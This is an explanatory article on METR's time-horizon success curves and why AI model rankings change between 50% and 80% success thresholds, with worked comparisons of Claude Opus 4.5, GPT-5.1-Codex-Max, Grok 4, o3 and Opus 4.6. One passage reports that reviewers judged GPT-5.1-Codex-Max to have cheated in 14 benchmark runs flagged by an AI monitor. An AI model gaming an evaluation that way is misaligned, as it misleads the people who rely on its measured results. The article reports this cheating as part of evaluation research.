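# Why AI model rankings change with the required success rate

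## How a success curve ranks models, and when two curves cross

Developers and independent evaluators rank AI models by having them attempt a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and counting how many each model completes. This count doesn't show how success depends on difficulty. If two models each complete 60 of 100 tasks, one may complete nearly all the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, while the other completes some of each. A success curve plots a model's probability of success against task difficulty. It shows how hard a task can get before the model falls below a required success rate, or threshold, such as 50%, 80% or 99%.

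When one model's curve falls faster than another's, the two curves cross, and the model that leads at a 50% success threshold can trail at a stricter one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max swapped ranks between the 50% and 80% thresholds in late 2025. Such a swap could reflect a real difference between the models or the way statisticians draw the curves. Telling which requires some knowledge of how evaluators measure a success curve and a little algebra.

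### How METR measures the curve

The best-known success curves come from METR, a research non-profit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out the method. It measures a task's difficulty by human time, which is how long a skilled person needs to do the task. METR's first task set, TH1.0, held 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script to convert data between two formats, with only examples to show the rules, takes close to an hour. One eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster on a graphics processor.

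METR timed skilled people on the tasks, in over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The professionals among them had about five years' experience on average. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes 10 minutes and another 40, the task counts as 20 minutes long. David Rein, who worked on the paper, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that some people take far longer than others and the geometric mean stops them from dominating the figure. METR excluded failed attempts, many of which happened for reasons that don't apply to machines, such as people getting bored or giving up early to move on to better-paying tasks. Excluding them probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. For 21 tasks, METR had no measured times and used its researchers' estimates.

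The AI model then attempts the same tasks. METR connects it to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands on a computer and see the results. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. In the 2025 paper, each agent attempted each task about eight times; according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the later practice is six attempts. A program scores every run. If a task allows partial scores, METR converts them to a pass or fail using a threshold that represents human performance. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for passes the agent got by cheating. METR doesn't count how long the agent takes. A "two-hour task" is one that takes a human two hours, and the agent is usually several times faster.

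METR has enlarged its task set as models have improved. In January 2026, TH1.1 expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By May, the larger set was also too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. TH2 followed in November 2026. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

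For each model, the runs yield a scatter of points, with human time along the bottom and the share of runs passed up the side. METR fits a logistic curve to it, an S-shaped curve that here runs downhill from near 100% on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's human time, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the function that turns any number into a probability. The other two numbers, h and β, come from the fit. The midpoint h is the human time at which the model succeeds half the time, because the bracket is zero when t = h and σ(0) is one half. The slope β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-2, from 2019, has a fitted midpoint of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, has one of 110 minutes.

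The slope is easier to grasp through odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In those terms the formula becomes

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

and each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of success by 2^(−β). With a β of 1, twice the human time means half the odds. With a β of 0.6, a flatter curve, the same doubling takes away only about a third of them. Plotted as the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) against the logarithm of human time, the S-curve becomes a straight line that falls by β for each unit of ln t. Some statisticians use logarithms to base 2 instead, among them Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Their β for the same curve is 0.69 times as large, so slopes from different papers need converting before anyone compares them.

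### The horizon at any threshold

Nguyen and Fithian define a model's horizon at a success rate q as the human time at which its success curve passes through q. The definition works for a curve of any shape, provided that it falls all the way. For the logistic curve, solving the odds equation for t gives the horizon at threshold p directly:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5, the bracketed term equals 1, so the 50% horizon is the midpoint h. At p = 0.8, it equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h·4^(−1/β). At p = 0.99, it equals 1/99, so the 99% horizon is h·99^(−1/β).

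The ratio between a model's 50% and 80% horizons is therefore 4^(1/β), which depends only on the slope β. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones, which corresponds to slopes from 1 down to about 0.77. Anyone who has a model's two published horizons can recover its slope by dividing ln 4 by the natural logarithm of their ratio.

For the same range of slopes, the formula gives a 99% horizon between 99 and roughly 380 times shorter than the midpoint. METR does not publish such figures. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of human completion time, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

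The 80% horizon has a milder version of the same problem. A curve with two adjustable numbers cannot bend separately at its top and bottom, so results on hard tasks affect the estimate for easy ones. If a new version of a model completes a few more very long tasks and performs as before on everything else, the fit raises the curve for long tasks partly by flattening it, which can lower the curve for short tasks. As METR acknowledges, an improvement on tasks that a model completes 20% of the time can therefore lower its 80% horizon. The note describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought, added as a check on the 50% trend, and recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

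### Where two curves cross

Take two models, A and B, with midpoints h_A and h_B and slopes β_A and β_B. Write L for the log-odds that correspond to a threshold: zero for 50%, about 1.39 for 80%, about 4.6 for 99%. Model A's horizon at that threshold satisfies ln t = ln h_A − L/β_A, and model B's satisfies the same equation with its own two numbers. The curves cross where the two horizons are equal:

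ln h_A − L/β_A = ln h_B − L/β_B

Collecting the terms in L gives the log-odds at the crossing point:

L = β_A·β_B·(ln h_A − ln h_B)/(β_B − β_A)

The function σ converts L into a success rate. The gap between the two log horizons changes at a constant rate as L rises, so it equals zero at exactly one value of L. The ranking therefore reverses between two thresholds if and only if the success rate at the crossing point lies between them.

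In a hypothetical example, model A has a midpoint of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.6, and model B has a midpoint of 120 minutes and a slope of 1. Their curves cross where L is 0.6 × 1 × ln 2 / 0.4, or 1.04, which corresponds to a success rate of 74%. Both models reach that rate on tasks of about 42 minutes.

| Threshold | Horizon of A | Horizon of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 hours | 8 hours | A |
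| 50% | 240 minutes | 120 minutes | A |
| 74% | 42 minutes | 42 minutes | tie |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 30 minutes | B |
| 95% | 1.8 minutes | 6.3 minutes | B |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 73 seconds | B |

Model A is twice as good as model B at one required success rate and a tenth as good at another. Model A succeeds half the time on a four-hour task, compared with a third of the time for model B, but on a ten-minute task model A succeeds 87% of the time and model B 92%.

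Any two straight lines with different slopes meet somewhere, so any two models with different fitted slopes have a crossing point, though often at a success rate nobody would check. If the model with the longer midpoint also has the steeper curve, L is negative, the crossing falls below 50%, and that model leads at every threshold from 50% upwards. The ranking can reverse at strict thresholds only if the model with the longer midpoint has the flatter curve. Even then, two models with nearly equal slopes may cross so close to 100% that no benchmark could detect it.

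A small change in either slope can move the estimated crossing a lot, because the formula divides by the difference between the slopes. If A's slope in the example were 0.7 instead of 0.6, with everything else unchanged, the crossing would move from 74% to 83%. A's 80% horizon would grow from 24 minutes to 33, putting A ahead at 80% as well.

Real estimates have larger errors than that. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A comparison between two models is somewhat more reliable than either figure, because both models attempt the same tasks and unusually easy tasks raise both estimates. METR still thinks it makes little sense to ask whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

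Errors in the human times affect a ranking less than one might expect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for the uncertainty in those times, which METR treats as exactly known, and the confidence intervals on the horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves every model's curve sideways by the same distance, so the ranking at any given success rate stays the same. If the people timed on the tasks had all been twice as fast, the invented models' curves would cross at 21 minutes instead of 42, still at a 74% success rate.

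### Curves that never cross

Suppose B's curve is A's curve shifted left on the log human time axis. Both curves fall as tasks get longer, so B's success rate is below A's at every human time, and the curves never cross. A's horizon is the same multiple of B's at every threshold. This holds for falling curves of any form, not just logistic ones. The ranking can reverse only if the curves differ in shape, which in a two-number logistic fit means they differ in β.

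Whether models get slopes of their own is a decision that the statistician makes before seeing any results. METR adapted its method from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised exams. In the usual two-parameter version of that theory, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is

p = σ(β_question·(ability − difficulty))

and the slope belongs to the question. A question with a steep slope separates strong candidates from weak ones sharply; one with a flat slope tells the examiner little. Kwa and colleagues made two changes. They fixed each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of its human time, where an exam statistician would estimate it from the answers. And they moved the slope from the task to the AI model. They had far fewer models than tasks, so one slope per model left fewer numbers to estimate, and they could fit each model without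 reference to the others.

The second change, giving a slope to each model instead of each question, means that rankings can reverse when the threshold changes. When each question has its own slope, a person of greater ability has a better chance on every question, whatever its slope, so no choice of threshold can reverse two people's order. Giving all models the same slope rules out reversals again, and METR's own researchers have found that a shared slope predicts held-out results slightly better than separate slopes do.

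In the basic shared-slope model, the curves are sideways-shifted copies of one another. Nguyen and Fithian also fit a version in which difficulty need not rise steadily with log human time, so the common curve can have a flat stretch in the middle. The curves in this version are not sideways copies, but they still cannot cross, because the log-odds of any two models differ by the same amount at every human time. A difference in shape is therefore necessary for a reversal but does not guarantee one.

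### Success over several attempts

A threshold on the success curve concerns a single attempt. Some benchmarks instead give a model k attempts at each task and report one of two other quantities. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds, and it suits work in which someone can check the results and keep a good one. The stricter pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, which matters when every attempt has consequences. For a task on which a model succeeds 80% of the time, with three independent attempts:

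pass@3 = 1 − (1 − 0.8)³ = 0.992

pass^3 = 0.8³ = 0.512

These measures can change the order of two models over a set of tasks, but not on a single task, where both measures rise whenever the success rate on one attempt rises. For example, a benchmark might have two tasks, with one model always completing the first and never the second, and the other completing each 40% of the time. On one attempt, the first model leads by 50% to 40%. With two attempts at each task, it still scores 50% on both pass@2 and pass^2, because its result on each task never changes. The second model scores 64% on pass@2, which puts it ahead, and 16% on pass^2, which puts it far behind.

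## Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, ranked at 50% and at 80%

OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, on 19 November 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days later. METR estimated Codex-Max's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. In December, it estimated Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest it had published for any model. At an 80% success rate, though, Codex-Max led, with a horizon of 32 minutes against 27 for Opus 4.5.

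METR attributed the wide gap between the two Opus 4.5 figures to the model's relatively better performance on long tasks, which flattened its success curve. Taken at face value, the figures would make Opus 4.5 the better choice for a half-day project where failure does little harm, and Codex-Max the better choice for half-hour jobs that must be done correctly.

### The two fitted curves

The published horizons are enough to reconstruct both curves. For Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon is 289/27 = 10.7 times the 80% horizon, which gives a slope of ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.58. For Codex-Max the ratio is 162/32 = 5.1 and the slope about 0.85. Doubling the human time therefore takes away a third of Opus 4.5's odds of success and 45% of Codex-Max's. The log-odds at the crossing point are

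L = 0.585 × 0.855 × ln(289/162) / (0.855 − 0.585) ≈ 1.07

which corresponds to a success rate of about 75%, on tasks that take people 46 minutes. The curves give these success rates at other lengths:

| Human time | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 88% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 79% | 81% |
| 46 minutes | 75% | 75% |
| 2 hours 42 minutes | 58% | 50% |
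| 8 hours | 43% | 28% |

One model's 80% horizon is 19% longer than the other's (32 minutes versus 27), but their fitted success rates differ by only two percentage points on a 30-minute task, compared with 15 on an eight-hour task. If a benchmark had 20 tasks of about 30 minutes and each model attempted each one six times, two points would be a difference of two or three successful runs out of 120.

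The Codex-Max horizons of 2 hours 42 minutes (162 minutes) at 50% and 32 minutes at 80% come from different publications, so they need a small correction. METR's November report gave an 80% horizon of "around 30m", and by January 2026 METR listed the 50% horizon as 173 minutes. Pairing 162 minutes with 30 moves the crossing to 76% and 39 minutes, while pairing 173 with 32 moves it to 74% and 49 minutes. Either way, the crossing falls between the two thresholds, much closer to 80% than to 50%.

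Opus 4.5's curve was unusually flat for its time. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* listed the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon for the models METR had measured. Opus 4.5 had the highest ratio, followed by a version of DeepSeek-R1 at 8.5 and xAI's Grok 4 at 7.1. OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to Codex-Max ranged from about 3.5 to 6.8, with no steady trend.

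### What each model got right and wrong

METR's first task set, TH1.0, had only 14 tasks that take people one to four hours. About six of them take two to four hours, and most of those are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer system to find a hidden piece of text. METR acknowledged that the shortage of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem.

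Opus 4.5's results on these long tasks differ greatly from its fitted curve. It succeeded on about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks, where the curve predicts 53% to 63%. On tasks of four to sixteen hours, it succeeded about half the time, compared with a predicted 33% to 53%. It completed none of the tasks between 16 and 32 hours, where the curve predicts a quarter to a third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, also did better on tasks of eight to sixteen hours than on tasks of two to four. Success rates for OpenAI's models, except o4-mini, mostly fell steadily as tasks got longer.

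Extra length probably didn't make tasks easier for Claude. The subject of the tasks may explain the dip at two to four hours, if Claude models are weaker at capture-the-flag exercises than at other work. Some readers of METR's data guessed that Anthropic avoids training its models on hacking because the skill is dangerous. But with about six tasks, most of them on one subject, nobody can separate the effect of subject from that of length.

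Some of the human times could also be wrong. METR had timed people on only six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and its researchers estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares such estimates with measured times and finds that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at eight hours might take two. If Opus 4.5 did well on several tasks whose lengths METR had overestimated, its 50% horizon would be too long and its curve too flat.

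Codex-Max completed every task that takes a person less than a minute. Opus 4.5 failed some of them, including some that take around 15 seconds. These failures have a disproportionate effect because a logistic curve puts the chance of success on very short tasks close to 100%, so a failure there flattens the fit. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes therefore depends partly on its results at 15 seconds and at eight hours.

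METR's tasks from about 2 to 30 minutes are also about equally difficult for AI models, so Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly flat stretch there when they fitted curves that could bend freely. They analysed 79 task families, which is consistent with the larger TH1.1 set, but METR kept most of TH1.0's tasks in that set, so TH1.0 probably has a similar stretch. On a flat stretch, a small change in success rate moves a model's 80% horizon by many minutes. Opus 4.5's 27 minutes is near the end of the stretch, and Codex-Max's 32 minutes is just beyond it. A straight line in log-odds can't show the flat stretch, so it gives each model a precise-looking horizon even if a 25-minute task is hardly more difficult than a five-minute one.

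### How much of the ranking is noise

At 50%, METR's confidence interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes for Codex-Max and from 109 to 1,225 minutes for Opus 4.5. Each model's point estimate lies inside the other's interval. METR considered the upper end for Opus 4.5 probably noise from limited data, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At 80%, the interval for Codex-Max ran from 9 to 80 minutes, which is much wider than the five-minute gap between the models.

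However, overlapping intervals alone don't show whether one model is better. METR calculates each interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and attempts from its data, with replacement, and refitting the curve to each sample. Much of the spread comes from the choice of tasks, which the models share, and METR's Codex-Max report describes the errors in different measurements as highly correlated. But METR runs this procedure separately for each model, so the published intervals don't measure the uncertainty in the difference between models.

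A rough calculation shows how much correlation between the two models' errors could increase confidence in each ranking. It assumes that the error in the logarithm of each horizon follows a normal distribution as wide as METR's interval implies. The chance that Opus 4.5 really leads at 50% is then about 79% if the errors are independent and about 93% if their correlation is 0.8. For the 80% horizons, if Opus 4.5's interval is as wide as Codex-Max's, the chance that Codex-Max really leads is 59% with independent errors and 69% with a correlation of 0.8. Codex-Max's lead would need a correlation of about 0.99 to meet the usual 95% confidence standard.

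The data moderately support Opus 4.5's lead at 50% but give very little support to Codex-Max's lead at 80%. It is more accurate to say that Opus 4.5 is ahead at 50% and about level with Codex-Max at 80% than to say that the ranking reverses. The two models' curves could still differ in slope, since a lead that shrinks to nothing, like a reversal, requires curves of different shapes.

In METR's Codex-Max report, the errors caused by flawed tasks largely cancelled out when two models were compared. METR identified seven problematic tasks. Some relied on tools that the agent lacked, and others had ambiguous instructions. Removing them raised Codex-Max's 50% horizon by about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The horizon of GPT-5, OpenAI's earlier model, rose by the same proportion, so the comparison between the two barely changed.

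METR also searched 385 of Codex-Max's runs for cheating. An AI monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers judged that the model had cheated in 14. Scoring those 14 as failures cut its 50% horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. The change affects only Codex-Max and is half as large as the gap between its 50% horizon and Opus 4.5's. METR had good reason to count the runs as failures, but the result shows that rescoring just 14 runs can move a horizon by an hour.

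The choice of scaffold can matter even more. METR's estimate for Codex-Max was below one hour in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, on a slightly different selection of tasks. METR used the scaffold that gave better results, so the published ranking compares particular combinations of model and scaffold.

The LessWrong post about 444 billion minutes gives an extreme example of an unstable crossing point. METR recorded how often its human participants failed, so one can fit a success curve to people as well. The post proposes defining an AI model's horizon as the task length, in human time, at which the model's curve falls below the human curve. Opus 4.5's slope was so close to the human one that the two curves met at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. If better-motivated people had done about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the curves would have crossed at 35.9 minutes. The post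 warns against taking the larger figure literally.

### Grok 4 and o3

A similar reversal appeared in July 2025, when METR added Grok 4 to its results. On TH1.0, Grok 4 had a 50% horizon of 109 minutes, compared with 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3. At 80%, o3 had the longer horizon, 21 minutes compared with 15 for Grok 4. The implied slopes are about 0.70 for Grok 4 and 0.93 for o3, and the curves cross at a success rate of 60%, on tasks of about an hour.

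Here, even Grok 4's lead over o3 at 50% is weak. The confidence intervals largely overlap, at 48 to 235 minutes for Grok 4 and 48 to 165 for o3. When METR ran o3 on the same tasks with different evaluation software, it measured a horizon of 78 minutes instead of 94, a difference as large as Grok 4's lead. Kwa and colleagues' paper gives o3 a horizon of 110 minutes, which would make the two models equal.

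At 80%, o3's horizon is 40% longer than Grok 4's, a larger relative gap than the one between Codex-Max and Opus 4.5. But both horizons fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where human time is probably a weak indicator of difficulty. Grok 4 also failed some tasks that take a person two to four seconds, some that take two to four minutes, and most that take two to four hours. The failures on very short tasks would have flattened its curve and lowered its 80% horizon, much as similar failures did for Opus 4.5.

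An assistant that sometimes fails a three-second task is unreliable in an ordinary sense, and somebody choosing a model for routine work would want to know about those failures. But the 80% horizon reports them poorly, because it turns a few failures on trivial tasks into a statement about 15-minute tasks. The success rate on short tasks would show the problem directly.

### The same comparisons on TH1.1

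METR re-estimated many of its horizons in early 2026, after enlarging its task set. The table gives METR's published figures for all four models, including the TH1.1 results from January and February 2026.

| Model | 50%, TH1.0 | 80%, TH1.0 | 50%, TH1.1 | 80%, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 5 h 20 min | 42 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 32 min | 3 h 57 min | 41 min |
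| Grok 4 | 1 h 49 min | 15 min | no estimate | no estimate |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 21 min | 2 h 1 min | 24 min |

On the new tasks, Opus 4.5 leads Codex-Max at both published thresholds, though by only one minute at 80%, so the ranking no longer reverses between them. The curves still cross because Opus 4.5 still has the flatter one. Its slope is now about 0.68, against 0.79 for Codex-Max. But the curves now cross at a success rate of about 82%, up from about 75%. Based on the curves, Codex-Max would lead at a 90% threshold, which METR doesn't report, with a time horizon of 15 minutes against 13 for Opus 4.5.

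The change in order at 80% is striking because the two releases share most of their tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that 155 tasks and 1,707 runs appear in both releases, and notes that the two are therefore not independent replications. Estimates from overlapping task sets should agree more often than estimates from separate ones.

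TH1.1 gives better evidence for Opus 4.5's lead at 50%. The confidence interval for its horizon narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes because the new set has more long tasks. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the lengths of the longest tasks are still mostly estimates. In March 2026, METR also corrected a fitting mistake that had made every curve slightly too flat. The correction generally raised 80% horizons and lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. An adjustment of that size could easily reverse a one-minute lead.

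The Grok 4 reversal has had no comparable test, because Grok 4 was not among the 14 of 33 models that METR re-estimated for the January release. The result for o3 on TH1.1 is not enough to test the reversal, since the new tasks changed the estimates for different models by different amounts. METR's estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) refitted 18 models with isotonic regression instead of a logistic curve. This method assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer, so failures on 15-second tasks have much less influence on the curve at half an hour. Opus 4.5 clearly leads Codex-Max at both success rates in this analysis, with a 50% horizon of 3.7 hours against 1.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours against 52.5 minutes. The isotonic curves also predicted held-out results somewhat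 better than METR's logistic ones, with a mean squared error of 0.1115 against 0.1212.

Isotonic regression has its own weakness. It fits a step function, so several models can drop below 80% at nearly the same task length. The 80% horizons of o3, Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Codex-Max are all between 49 and 53 minutes, although OpenAI released Codex-Max seven months after o3. A group of difficult tasks just beyond that length would produce such a cluster. If that is the cause, the large gap between Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 at 80% may depend on how each model did on a few tasks of about an hour.

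## Claude Opus 4.6 and the effect of failures on easy tasks

Switching from a logistic curve to isotonic regression more than doubled Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon on the same underlying results. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Alexander Barry's March 2026 note for METR, examines how much such choices matter. Most of its examples concern Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At the time, Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon METR had measured, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of 0.60, nearly as flat as the 0.58 of Opus 4.5's first curve.

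Barry took Opus 4.6's results, turned every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success, and refitted the curve. The altered model never does worse than the real one. Yet its 50% horizon is only 9 hours, while its 80% horizon is over 2 hours, almost twice the real model's. An 80% horizon of exactly two hours would mean a slope of about 0.92, and the two curves would then give these success rates:

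| Human time | Real results | Altered results |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 88% |
| 5 hours 20 minutes | 62% | 62% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 29% |

If the real and altered versions of Opus 4.6 were two products, the real one would rank higher at METR's 50% threshold and the altered one at its 80% threshold, even though the real one does no better on any task. A reversal in fitted horizons therefore does not prove that each model is better than the other on some tasks.

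### Why better results can lower a horizon

METR's software chooses h and β to maximise the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable a given curve makes the observed results:

log-likelihood = Σ w·[S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

For each task in the sum, S is the share of attempts that succeeded, p is the success rate on the curve, and w is a weight that keeps large families of similar tasks from dominating. When p is 99.9%, a success barely changes the total, but a failure subtracts ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

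On a 15-second task, the steeper of the two curves above implies one failure in about 1,170 attempts, and the flatter one implies one in 115. A failure on that task therefore lowers the steep curve's total by 2.3 more than the flat curve's. A failure on a 24-hour task favours the steep curve by only 0.17. Ignoring the weights, about 14 failures on 24-hour tasks would offset one failure on a 15-second task.

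A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore flatten the fitted line. The line still has to match the many results on tasks of medium difficulty, so it pivots around a point among them. For Opus 4.6, that point is at a task length of about five hours and a 62% success rate. The flatter line is lower for shorter tasks and higher for longer ones, so it falls to 80% at a shorter task length and to 50% at a longer one.

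Failures on very long tasks would normally limit this second effect, but TH1.1 has no tasks over 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), reports that TH1.1 has 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and that Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. Very little data constrains the right-hand end of the model's curve. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially in Barry's test, probably because the others were further from the limit of the task set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that TH2 includes far longer tasks. These should limit the effect for a model of Opus 4.6's ability.

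The test probably exaggerates the influence of trivial tasks, because it erases failures on ten-minute tasks as well as ten-second ones. A model may fail a ten-minute programming task because the task is hard for it. Barry also left out SWAA, the 66 very short tasks in TH1.1, and the horizons changed by less than 10%. Leaving out tasks removes successes as well as failures, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. But the small change suggests that failures on tasks of one to 15 minutes caused much of the flattening.

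Failures on hard tasks can also distort a fit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of one-to-two-hour tasks in METR's first release, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on LessWrong, attributes this to the model's complete failure on tasks of two to four hours, which lowered the fitted curve at one hour. The isotonic fit in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, which distant failures affect much less, gives 58 minutes. The distortion may therefore have been small, or limited to the early task set.

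### The regularisation error

The fitting mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 was an extra term in this calculation. Instead of maximising the log-likelihood alone, the software maximised

C × log-likelihood − β²

with C set to 10. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation, and use it to keep a fit from reaching extreme values when data are scarce. Here it pulled every slope towards zero, the value at which success wouldn't depend on human time at all. METR corrected the mistake by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

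The penalty's effect on a model's 50% horizon depended on the model's ability. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve pivots around a point above 50%, and flattening the curve lengthens the horizon. A weak model fails most of the tasks, so its curve pivots around a point below 50%, and flattening it shortens the horizon.

For Opus 4.6, the correction cut the 50% horizon from about 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes and raised the 80% horizon from 63 minutes to 70. The slope of the curve rose from 0.53 to 0.60. METR's earlier figures had therefore exaggerated both the length of the 50% horizon and the flatness of the curve, the combination that makes rankings reverse at strict thresholds.

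### Other curves for the same results

Barry tried eleven alternatives to the corrected fit, several of which allow for more failures on easy tasks. One of these, the reliability ceiling, multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, so that a model always has at least a one-in-200 chance of failing. This figure is loosely based on research that puts people's failure rate on trivial tasks between one in 200 and one in 100. Another version combines the ceiling with a beta-binomial distribution, which accounts for the fact that repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result.

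The Cauchy curve, p = 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, approaches 100% much more slowly than the logistic curve. At x = 5, the logistic curve gives a 0.7% chance of failure and the Cauchy curve gives 6.3%. The Weibull curve comes from the study of survival times, and here failure at a task takes the place of death.

Another remedy keeps the curve but changes how the fit counts errors. If the curve predicts a 99.9% success rate on a task and the model succeeds 90% of the time, the squared gap is only about 0.01. Minimising squared gaps instead of maximising the likelihood therefore removes most of the influence of failures on easy tasks. Barry did this with both the logistic and the Cauchy curve.

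Four more methods assume little about the curve's shape: isotonic regression, a monotone spline (a smooth falling curve), a rolling average over tasks of similar length, and LOESS, which fits a separate line around each point. The eleventh alternative gives all models the same slope.

Across the reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varies by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Other models' horizons generally vary less. The alternative methods mostly lower recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and raise their 80% horizons, by up to 100%.

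The reliability ceiling changes Opus 4.6's horizons less than the short-task test might suggest. It lowers the 50% horizon only to about 11 hours 10 minutes and raises the 80% horizon only to about 77 minutes. The ceiling allows for one failure in 200, and the model evidently failed short tasks more often than that. LOESS, which relies on results near each task length, gives an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, slightly below the logistic figure. The logistic curve therefore may not underestimate this model's 80% horizon.

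Tests on held-out results disagree about which curve is best. Barry left out one task family at a time, refitted each model's curve, and predicted the missing results. The shared slope did best, while LOESS, Weibull and most of the logistic versions did about equally well. Isotonic regression was not in that group, although it had beaten the logistic curve in Gulyas's comparison. The design of the tests may explain the disagreement, because a flexible curve can fit the quirks of a few similar tasks, which doesn't help when the whole family is left out.

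### Public and private tasks

METR has published about 15% of the TH1.1 tasks, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of long machine-learning research problems. Because models might have trained on the published tasks, Barry repeated the fits using only the private ones. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of the fall comes from RE-Bench. On four RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, while Opus 4.6 had 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench tasks mostly involve optimising a measurable result, which Opus 4.6 also does well in other tests. Barry thinks the scores are probably legitimate and that the fall shows how much a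 few tasks can matter.

Excluding the public tasks shifts the whole curve, lowering both horizons. The 80% horizon drops from 70 minutes to about 51, while the slope rises only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.65. The choice of tasks can therefore change a model's apparent ability by a large factor without changing its slope much.

### Errors in human time

Errors in the recorded human times flatten a model's success curve even if the model never fails an easy task. Suppose a model completes every task that really takes a human less than four hours and none that takes longer, so its true success rate drops from 100% to zero at four hours. If the recorded times are wrong by up to a factor of four in either direction, some tasks recorded at two hours really take six, and the model fails them. Some recorded at ten hours really take three, and the model completes them. The recorded success rate then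 declines gradually between one hour and 16, and a logistic fit gives a gentle slope even though the model's limit is sharp.

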